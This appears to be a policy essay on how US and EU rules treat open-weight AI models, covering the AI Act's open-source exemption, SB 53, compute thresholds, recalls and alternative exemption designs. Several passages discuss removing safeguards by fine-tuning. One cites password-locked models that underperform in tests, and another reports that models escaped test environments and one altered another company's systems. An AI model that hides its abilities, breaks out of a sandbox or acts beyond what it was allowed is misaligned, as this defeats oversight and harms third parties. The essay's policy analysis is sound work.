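The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including open-weight models. Xinhua reported that models exempt at first might face review if their abilities increased sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, said that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had.

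Such a change would base the exemption on capability instead of publication. It would be fairly easy to carry out, because a developer chooses when to upload its weights and could wait 30 days. But deciding when an open model has reached the frontier would be hard if the people who must decide have never defined "state-of-the-art".

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text. The non-profit Protect Democracy also filed one on 7 August, titled *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

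On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

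The Accord commits companies rather than types of model. Five of the six signatories, all but Anthropic, have published open weights. This count credits SpaceX with the older Grok models from xAI, which it acquired in February 2026. If auditors examine everything a signatory releases, the Accord could bring some outside scrutiny to open models that the August framework leaves out. If the standards cover only each company's most capable systems, they may miss most open releases. Smaller open-weight developers have not signed the Accord.

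### State laws and open weights

SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener, nearly became law and would have been hard for open developers to obey. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk, and be able to shut a model down completely.

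Open-source advocates pointed out that nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They also feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies. Wiener responded with amendments that would limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and make anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result.

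The second amendment helped less than it seemed to, because stripping a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible for such a cheap modification. Supporters could reply that this was the bill's purpose, since a developer should not publish a model's weights if it can foresee that people will easily turn the model into a weapon. Opponents thought the rule would stop open releases of large models altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

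A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model they release, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

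SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. The law's one allowance for open release is that a large developer's framework has to cover protection against theft only for unreleased weights. A company that publishes its weights therefore does not have to explain how it will keep them secret.

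The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule would have burdened open developers most, because they cannot add safeguards after release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It exempts universities doing academic research, but not companies that release weights openly.

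Perhaps few open-weight models reach either law's threshold in practice. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D its developer would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 operations. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The formula leaves this out, so the model's actual total could be closer to the threshold. Still, a model can be well inside the EU's systemic-risk category and have no duties under the state laws.

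### The EU exempts small models, Washington large ones

Suppose a US company with a billion dollars in revenue trains a model, Egret, with 2 × 10^26 operations. Egret is as good at hacking as the best closed models and better than any open one. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat it depending on how the company released it. For comparison, the last row shows how the EU would treat the much smaller Heron.

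| Rule | Weights public, Apache 2.0 | Weights public, licence bans military use | Weights private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, had it taken effect | No export licence | No export licence | Export licence for most foreign recipients |
| White House framework, as reported in August | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary testing |
| SB 53 | Report and framework | Report and framework | Report and framework |
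| EU AI Act | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| EU AI Act, applied to Heron | Copyright policy and training summary only | Probably documentation too | Documentation too |

The first two columns differ only for Heron, because only the EU has an exemption that depends on the licence. Egret loses that exemption under the EU's systemic-risk cut-off, whatever its licence permits. The White House framework does not cover Heron in any form, because Heron is not state of the art. Its exemption makes a difference only for models like Egret, where a mistake would do the most harm.

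Neither government has had to apply its exemption to a case like this. If an American company published a model as capable as Egret, it would have to notify the European Commission and assess the risks, but US officials would have no invitation to offer the company under the August terms.

### Pressure to restrict Chinese models

While the White House was sparing American open models, other politicians wanted to restrict Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, adopted these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise.

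The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing more American open models. So they object to where the developer is based, which neither a licence nor publication can change, rather than to open weights as such.

Axios reports that in 2025 the US administration discussed an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered supply-chain restrictions, a public warning against using the models, and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

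The Entity List seems badly suited to the purpose. It mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, but the concern here is what they download from one, and the export rules don't cover published weights. A liability rule for hosts would have more effect because it would apply to companies with offices and money in the United States, though not to someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own machines.

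Any of these rules would also have to deal with modified models. If an American firm fine-tunes Qwen and sells the result under a new name, a federal contractor may not know where the weights came from. RedMonk found models with the wrong licence labels on Hugging Face, which suggests that a contractor could not rely on the label to find out.

The White House had more influence over closed models than over open-weight ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It could do this because every customer had to go through the developer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government that wants to limit access has to regulate the users, the hosts or the act of publication, and regulating publication raises a constitutional question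 in the United States.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before publishing. In the 1990s the government controlled the export of encryption software. It let the cryptographer Phil Karn send a book of encryption code abroad, but not a disk containing the same code.

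Two federal appeals courts heard First Amendment challenges to these controls. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), one court held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the other held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government had meanwhile relaxed its rules, so the Supreme Court never settled the matter.

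Supporters of open weights can argue that weights are information too, and that researchers publish them so that others can study and build on their work. But the reasoning in *Junger* does not carry over easily, because people can read source code to learn what a developer thinks, and they don't read 70 billion weights for that purpose. An automated calculation produced the weights, which is also why their copyright status is uncertain. Even when code is speech, the government has some room to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs.

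Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove that the work is unprotected. If Congress made the August framework compulsory for open weights, its 30-day limit might meet the first requirement. Its undefined terms and classified benchmarks would make the other two hard to meet, because a developer could hardly contest a decision without knowing the standard.

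The question is slightly different for restrictions on Chinese weights, because a company operating in China has no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about communist propaganda sent by post. The government would point to *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The Court based that decision on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers sends no data to Alibaba, so the government would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the weights.

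The House chairs' main proposal largely avoids the problem of prior restraint, because the government has wide freedom to decide what it and its contractors use. SB 53 also avoids this problem. Developers must publish information about their models, but they do not need California's permission to publish the weights.

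## Which safety duties still bind an openly released model, and can they be met?

Developers in the EU do not need the government's permission to publish weights. But if a model has systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act gives its provider four safety duties, whatever the licence. The article has no separate rules for weights that anyone can download. The provider of an open model can do most of the required work before release. After release, it can still monitor for problems but can do much less about them.

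### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The non-profit that publishes the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, runs an online guide to the Act. Under the article, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
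- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article gives little detail on how to do this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more in its chapter on safety and security. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Following it is the simplest way to show compliance, but it is not conclusive proof. Under the Guidelines, the Commission expects providers that do not follow the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These providers may also get more requests for information.

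The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all of which have published some weights. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Before the weights are public

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and assess the model again. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers.

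Deciding what is acceptable is harder for an open model. Under the Code, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The developer's safeguards must also be robust enough for the planned method of release, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as one way of attacking them.

Suppose the developer of Egret, the US model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, tests it on a set of simulated cyberattacks. Egret refuses most of the requests and completes 2% of the attacks. After the testers train the refusals away, it completes 60%. If the developer keeps Egret on its own servers, it can argue that monitoring, filters and account bans will keep the real risk close to that of the 2% result. If it publishes the weights, anyone who can repeat the retraining can remove the refusals, so the developer has to justify releasing a model that completes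 60% of the attacks. It must also leave a safety margin, because others may later find ways to make Egret more capable.

Many of the usual safeguards therefore do little in an open release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists request limits, access controls, watermarks and monitoring among the measures that people bypass when they run a model themselves. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection because the model never learns it, although someone else could train the model on that material. A developer can also offer the model through its own servers before publishing the weights, which gives it time to find faults while it can still correct them for everyone.

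If the risks remain unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. The Code suggests restricting the model through its licence as one possible response. A developer whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold loses no exemption by doing this, but a licence clause does little to stop people who already intend to break the law.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one that has already been assessed. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is a short delay before a release that nobody can reverse.

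The reporting schedule suits hosted models better than open ones. A signatory must adopt its safety framework, a general description of how it manages risk, at least two weeks before release. But its report on each model, with the test results, is due only by the day of release. The AI Office can let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the provider immediately sends an interim one justifying its decision. The office could still ask for changes to a hosted model after reading the results, but people might have been downloading an open model's weights for three weeks by then.

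### After the weights are public

The table shows how the duties change on publication for a developer that follows the Code.

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Full testing, including attacks on the safeguards | Continues, and outsiders can test the model too |
| Reducing risks | Filter data, train refusals, delay or cancel publication | Issue warnings, tools and corrected versions, but existing copies stay as they are |
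| Incident reporting | Set up ways for people to report problems | Continues, but depends on what other people notice |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the weights from theft | Ends |

De Gregorio, writing about a draft of the European Commission's Code, argued that its monitoring measures did not address the risks of weights that were already public. This is a little too harsh on the final version, which suggests several methods that do not require access to users' computers, such as paying people to report flaws and looking for signs of misuse in public forums, software repositories and known malware. An open developer can learn about misuse this way but usually can't stop it.

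Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already been assessed. Publishing the weights counts as access, but evaluators are also entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards. If Egret's developer publishes only a version that refuses some requests and has an internal version that never refuses, it must still give evaluators access to the internal version.

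The Code defines monitoring as lasting until the model is no longer available on the market. Egret's developer could therefore take down its files and argue that the duty had ended, even if thousands of copies were still in use. The AI Office could reply that other websites were still offering the model.

A signatory must report a serious incident within a fixed time: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

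Suppose someone uses Egret to disable a city's water supply. If the attacker used Egret through the developer's servers, the developer could look up the account and read the requests. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the developer might find out months later from a police report, or never. Under the Code, signatories are to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, but they have to report only to the best of their knowledge. The developer of an open model can therefore comply while knowing very little about how people misuse it.

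An incident is also harder to resolve when the model's weights are public. The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which requires corrective measures that include assessing and reducing the related systemic risks. A developer that hosts its own model could do this by changing its filters. Egret's developer could publish a safer version, but the attacker would still have the old one.

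The cybersecurity duty is the only one that loses its purpose entirely, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. Article 55 sets no end date for this duty, but the Code ends it once the weights are public. The Code also exempts any model less capable than at least one downloadable model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Publishing Egret would therefore relieve the developers of weaker closed models of their security commitments under the Code. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things.

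Signatories must update their reports to the AI Office if something undermines their original case for release, such as an incident involving a similar model. If the model is hosted, its developer can then add safeguards or switch it off. A developer that has released the weights openly may have to report a risk that is no longer acceptable and that it cannot remove.

### What a recall could achieve

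Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine. Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but the Act does not define them for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market, and recalling one means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, Egret's developer could largely carry out a withdrawal by deleting its own files and asking hosting sites to do the same. It could not fully recall the model, because it does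 not know who has copies and cannot disable them.

A recall order could still reduce the number of people using Egret. Companies that had built Egret into their products would have a strong reason to replace it, since they could hardly claim later that they had not known about the fault. But people who wanted Egret for the ability that prompted the recall would be the least likely to delete it.

The order would also bind only the provider. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over a hosting site or a company that merely has a copy, so authorities would need other laws to act against them. Under a free licence, the developer also could not withdraw permission to use and share the model just because the Commission had asked for a recall.

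Stopping a release beforehand would work much better. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

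The Commission can use this power only if it learns of the model in time. It should receive a notification about Egret before the main training run. It receives none for a model like Heron, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so officials may first hear of the model when its developer announces that people can download it.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Once weights are public, other people modify them and release the results. Few of these people use enough compute to become providers themselves. The European Commission's Guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model, as a rough sign that a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

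Suppose a law firm fine-tunes all of Heron's 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of contracts. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, this takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

A third of Heron's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^24, roughly 32,000 times as much. The firm is nowhere near becoming a provider.

The rule is easier to picture in tokens. The number of parameters is the same in the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out:

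6 × P × D(new) > (6 × P × D(original))/3

D(new) > D(original)/3

Heron's developer used 9.5 trillion tokens, so someone modifying the model would need about 3.2 trillion to reach the threshold, far more text than most companies could collect. The same proportion applies to a model of any size. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage.

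If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of 10^23 for a model without systemic risk. In Heron's case this would be about 79 billion tokens, still 800 times what the law firm used. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission uses a third of 10^25. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says its approach lets the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulation.

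A company would cross the threshold if it used about 6.7 × 10^25 operations to modify Egret. It would then have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

But compute measures the effort behind a modification better than the danger it creates. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training compared with creating the model, so someone who removed Egret's and posted the result would be far below the threshold. Since the threshold is only indicative, the AI Office could still argue that the change had significantly increased the systemic risk and made this person a provider. Pursuing that argument would be difficult if the person had acted anonymously. And if they had posted the model as a hobby, outside any commercial activity, they would not have placed it on the market.

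In practice, this leaves the original developer to consider the danger in advance. The Commission accepts that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk, but it does not say the same of smaller modifications. The Code also requires developers to test safeguards against fine-tuning, which suggests that they should expect people to try to remove those safeguards.

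### What the weights do not reveal

The Act waives some documentation requirements for open models without systemic risk, which raises the question of whether open weights can replace that documentation. Lawmakers thought that openness provided enough transparency, except about training data and copyright.

Researchers with Heron's weights can see how the model is built and run any test on it as often as they like. They can check, for example, whether it gives worse medical advice in Greek than in English. The waived technical documentation would not have given them any of this, because only the authorities can ask to see it. Independent researchers learn more from an open model with no documentation than from a closed model whose documentation they can't see.

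But the weights don't contain the history of the model's testing. Suppose Heron's developer discovered that an early version recommended dangerous doses of a common medicine for children. It trained the model on corrected answers, then retested it with the same questions. An outsider who tried a few ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. The test record would show the original problem and that the developer had checked the fix only with questions used in training. With that record, a company building a product for pharmacies would know what to test.

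The results of some tests cannot be recovered from a model's weights. For example, to find out whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous task, researchers can give one group access to it and compare their results with those of a group without access. An outsider could repeat the experiment, but would have to recruit participants and pay for it, and every company that needed the answer might have to do the same.

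The value of the missing record depends on how much the developer tested. The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires providers to document their testing and its results, but it does not list safety tests that they must run. A closed developer that never tested for dangerous abilities would have little to record. A careful open developer may publish its results voluntarily. Still, published weights are a poor substitute for records of how the developer tested a model, even though they can replace documents that describe what it does.

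More models could come under this lighter regime as the best ones improve. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 training operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to focus on the most advanced ones, for instance by updating the threshold.

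This would spare many developers work that the experts never meant them to do. But if the threshold rises with the frontier, an openly licensed model that is a year behind could regain the exemption without becoming any less dangerous, even if it is better at planning cyberattacks than any model that existed when the Act passed.

### How capable and well documented are open models?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models within a year of the best closed ones. If they stay that close, most of what a leading closed model can do today will soon be available in a downloadable one. The lag gives defenders some time if somebody tests the closed models thoroughly and acts on the results.

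MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built a set of tests called OCCULT to measure how much language models could help cyberattackers. One part uses multiple-choice questions on a wide range of knowledge useful in attacks, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 answered over 90% of them correctly. De Gregorio sees this as a sign of knowledge that attackers could readily use, but acknowledges the limits of multiple-choice tests. A model can know how an attack works and still fail to carry one out. Open models have also improved a great deal since R1's release in January 2025, so its score probably understates what they know now.

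There is less evidence on safety reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code, found no public safety framework for three of the companies it assessed. This is a rough measure of how carefully developers release models, because a company may test its models without publishing a framework, or publish one and apply it badly.

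Counting the safety reports on open models would be difficult even if every developer followed the Code. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers don't have to write such a report for a model that isn't classified as posing systemic risk, whether it is open or closed.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

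People who test an open model do not depend on its developer's goodwill. The Code forbids signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, but it normally lets signatories delay the publication of findings by up to 30 business days. Someone who has downloaded Heron can test it without an agreement and publish the results the same day. This independence matters most when the findings would embarrass the developer.

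Defenders can use open models too. De Gregorio describes AI systems that detect intrusions, help to contain them and look for flaws in software. With an open model, a hospital could run such a system on its own computers without sending records of its network to another company. But attackers can use the same model to look for the same flaws, and they can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while the hospital stays vulnerable until someone has written and installed a fix.

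Supporters of open release also argue that regulators should consider how much danger a new model adds, rather than how dangerous it is in isolation. If a similar model is already public, criminals can use that one, and stopping the new release would deprive honest users of a tool while protecting hardly anyone. This argument is persuasive for a single release but less so for a long series. If one public model completes 10% of a set of simulated attacks and each of the next ten completes 3 percentage points more than the one before, no single release looks important, but the last model completes 40%.

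The European Commission's Code allows a limited version of the argument. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and creates no materially different risks. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer therefore can't justify releasing a dangerous model just because an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face.

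The developer must also know enough about the reference model. For a rival's model, the Code assumes this only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess that model's risks itself. Under the Code, the weights are only part of that information.

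## How else could an exemption be drawn?

The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on a model's licence. An official can read a licence in minutes but will learn little from it about who released the model or what the model can do. Critics have suggested other conditions, and the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* dates the final text's publication to 24 July 2026.

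Four questions help to compare the options. Can a regulator check the condition for exemption cheaply? Could a large firm technically meet the condition without serving its purpose? Does the exemption cover people who cannot afford to comply with the rules? Would any duties still apply to dangerous models?

### Exempting openness itself

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants lawmakers to use its own definition of open source AI. Its best argument is that if the law leaves compliance to the companies that build on a model, the exemption should go to developers who tell those companies enough about the training data to check it for problems, including deliberately planted bad examples.

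Under the definition, a developer can provide a detailed description instead of publishing data that it cannot lawfully publish, such as works that EU copyright law lets it train on but not redistribute. But an official needs expertise to judge the description.

People who use open models disagree about what "open" means. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum on open models, found that some members insisted on training code and data, while others cared more about how much freedom a model gave them than about whether it met a definition. Adopting the OSI's text would therefore give one organisation's view the force of law. Lawmakers could at least copy version 1.0 of the definition into the Act, so that the OSI could not later change who is exempt.

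Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would instead score many components and let regulators set a cutoff, so that lobbyists have no "single pressure point". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, also want the law to treat components separately, because opening each one involves different trade-offs. A regulator could borrow the ranking in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades releases by how complete and how open their components are. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend it for deciding which AI systems are open enough to count as digital public goods.

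Lawmakers could also do this without a total score, by excusing a developer only from filing what it has already published. Heron's developer has published the model's architecture and instructions, so it would not have to send them to the companies that use Heron. It would still have to keep records of its tests unless it published those too. Such a rule would provide the main thing that open weights lack, which is a history of testing.

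A developer could publish every component of a model that hardly anyone can afford to modify. *When Openness Fails* (2025) describes this problem, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that companies might exploit it deliberately. The problem is serious if the exemption is meant to spread economic benefits. It matters less if the exemption is meant to replace private documents with public ones, because a test report is just as informative when the model needs expensive hardware.

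### Exempting small developers

Cost is a reason to exempt universities, non-profits and small firms, whatever licence they use. Officials could check a developer's legal form, staff and turnover cheaply, and a company like Meta would not qualify. No prominent organisation seems to be campaigning for this option, but the EU already makes allowances for small firms. In the Commission's Omnibus proposal, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act's support for innovation focuses particularly on small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps".

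Researchers would also gain, because an open licence now only partly exempts them, as *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out.

A large company could try to get round the limit by funding a university laboratory or setting up a small subsidiary to release its model's weights. EU rules on small firms deal with subsidiaries by counting linked companies together, but a research grant is harder to classify. The Act already exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that this does not clearly exclude commercial research. It compares the risk to Japan's use of a research exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

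A small developer can also make a dangerous model, so this exemption would need a separate cut-off based on risk. Large firms would lose one incentive to publish openly, but that incentive is probably too small for its loss to change many plans.

### Ending the exemption at a capability threshold

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that the conditions for releasing weights become stricter as models become more capable. Government safety institutes would help to develop tests and risk thresholds for specific threats, such as help with making a pathogen. Developers could still publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a threshold, only vetted researchers could download its weights, through an application process like the one for the medical database UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the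 model in a closed environment without getting the weights.

Lawmakers could adopt the capability threshold without restricting downloads. The exemption would end once a model could do certain dangerous things, however little compute its developer had used. This rule would cover capable models distilled from larger ones, which the compute threshold can miss. The capability threshold should be fixed so that older models do not regain the exemption as the best ones improve. Qiu and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis supports larger incentives for opening stronger models, but it does not account for misuse.

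Testing a model costs more than reading its licence, and developers could manipulate the results. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that some will choose benchmarks on which their models do badly. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude whose test performance depended on a password. A regulator could reduce both kinds of manipulation by choosing the tests itself and having independent evaluators run them.

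AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that such rules burden open developers most, because these developers cannot control their models after release. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that also opposes prohibiting open weights, though it concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks". ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

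If an exemption ended, the developer could still publish after doing the paperwork, so ending it is not a ban. This reasoning does not apply to the plan to limit downloads to vetted researchers. In the United States, that plan would also need the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different reward for testing. The leading US developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, a developer would get this protection if it committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection could be worth far more to developers than a waiver of paperwork, but a fixed schedule might pressure evaluators to pass models.

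### Exempting nobody

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing weights is a business decision that should not affect a developer's safety duties. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason for this to exempt the model from the tests that version 1.1 needed.

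Opponents say that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. This reply is weak, since the developer of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning or can close an account. A better reply is that evaluators can measure what the model does without its safeguards before the developer decides whether to publish it.

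MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, which are subject to US law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Neither approach would do much about a copy on someone's own computer abroad, and MacCarthy hopes for cooperation with China on that problem.

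If every developer had the same duties, open developers would have some they cannot perform, such as shutting down every copy of a model. Lawmakers could therefore require each developer to do only what is in its power. The Omnibus's rule on image generators and the Code of Practice both offer precedents. The Open Source Initiative found terms in the Code's first draft that open-source projects could not have met. The third draft made one of these, an acceptable use policy, optional.

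Developers choose how much control to give up, so if their duties shrank with their control, they could shed duties by publishing the weights. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting stricter pre-release duties for models that the developer will not be able to correct afterwards. They would still have to reduce the paperwork for small developers, who would otherwise be worse off than they are now.

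### Keeping the rule and enforcing it

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is early to call the present exemption a failure. The Commission can also clarify the rule without new legislation. According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024, since updated), the draft Guidelines did not include the permission for safety-related licence terms. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, written by members of the European Parliament, asks for clarification rather than a new law, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* recommends technical standards that specify what developers must open.

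To enforce the rule, the AI Office needs to know who is relying on it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines what people who publish on Hugging Face write about the Act, and suggests that some may rely on the exemption without meeting its conditions. Their statements about compliance are often a few sentences long and focus more on who is responsible than on how they comply. Many of these people probably have no duties under the Act, but a large developer could be just as vague.

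A register of exemption claims would give the AI Office a list to check. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models report their training compute, test results and open-source status to a national database before deployment. Companies that use such models would have to check that the models are registered. A register for the exemption could be much simpler, with only the developer's name, the licence, the training compute and a link to the weights, so filling it in would take little time.

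Enforcing the existing test cannot make it more demanding. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition minimalist, and Maris, in *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, accuses companies of exploiting the exemption for open-washing. Defenders of the exemption can answer that it waives only paperwork, and that a stricter definition would not make anyone evaluate a model for dangerous abilities.

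### The proposals compared

The table judges each proposal on its own. Only the last row includes the Act's present cut-off for systemic risk.

| Proposal | Can a regulator check it cheaply? | Can a large firm meet it in form only? | Does it spare those who cannot afford compliance? | Does it leave dangerous models without duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI's definition | Partly: files are easy to check, data descriptions are not | Possibly, with a vague data description | Only if they publish or describe nearly everything | Yes: a fully open model can be dangerous |
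| Graded by component | No: there are many items to judge | Less easily, if each waiver requires a matching publication | Partly: they still file what they don't publish | It can: publishing test results does not reduce the risk |
| Small developers only | Yes: from accounts and staff numbers | Only through another organisation | Yes | Yes, if a small developer makes them |
| Capability threshold | No: it needs expert testing | Possibly, by hiding abilities in tests | Yes, below the threshold | No, if the tests work |
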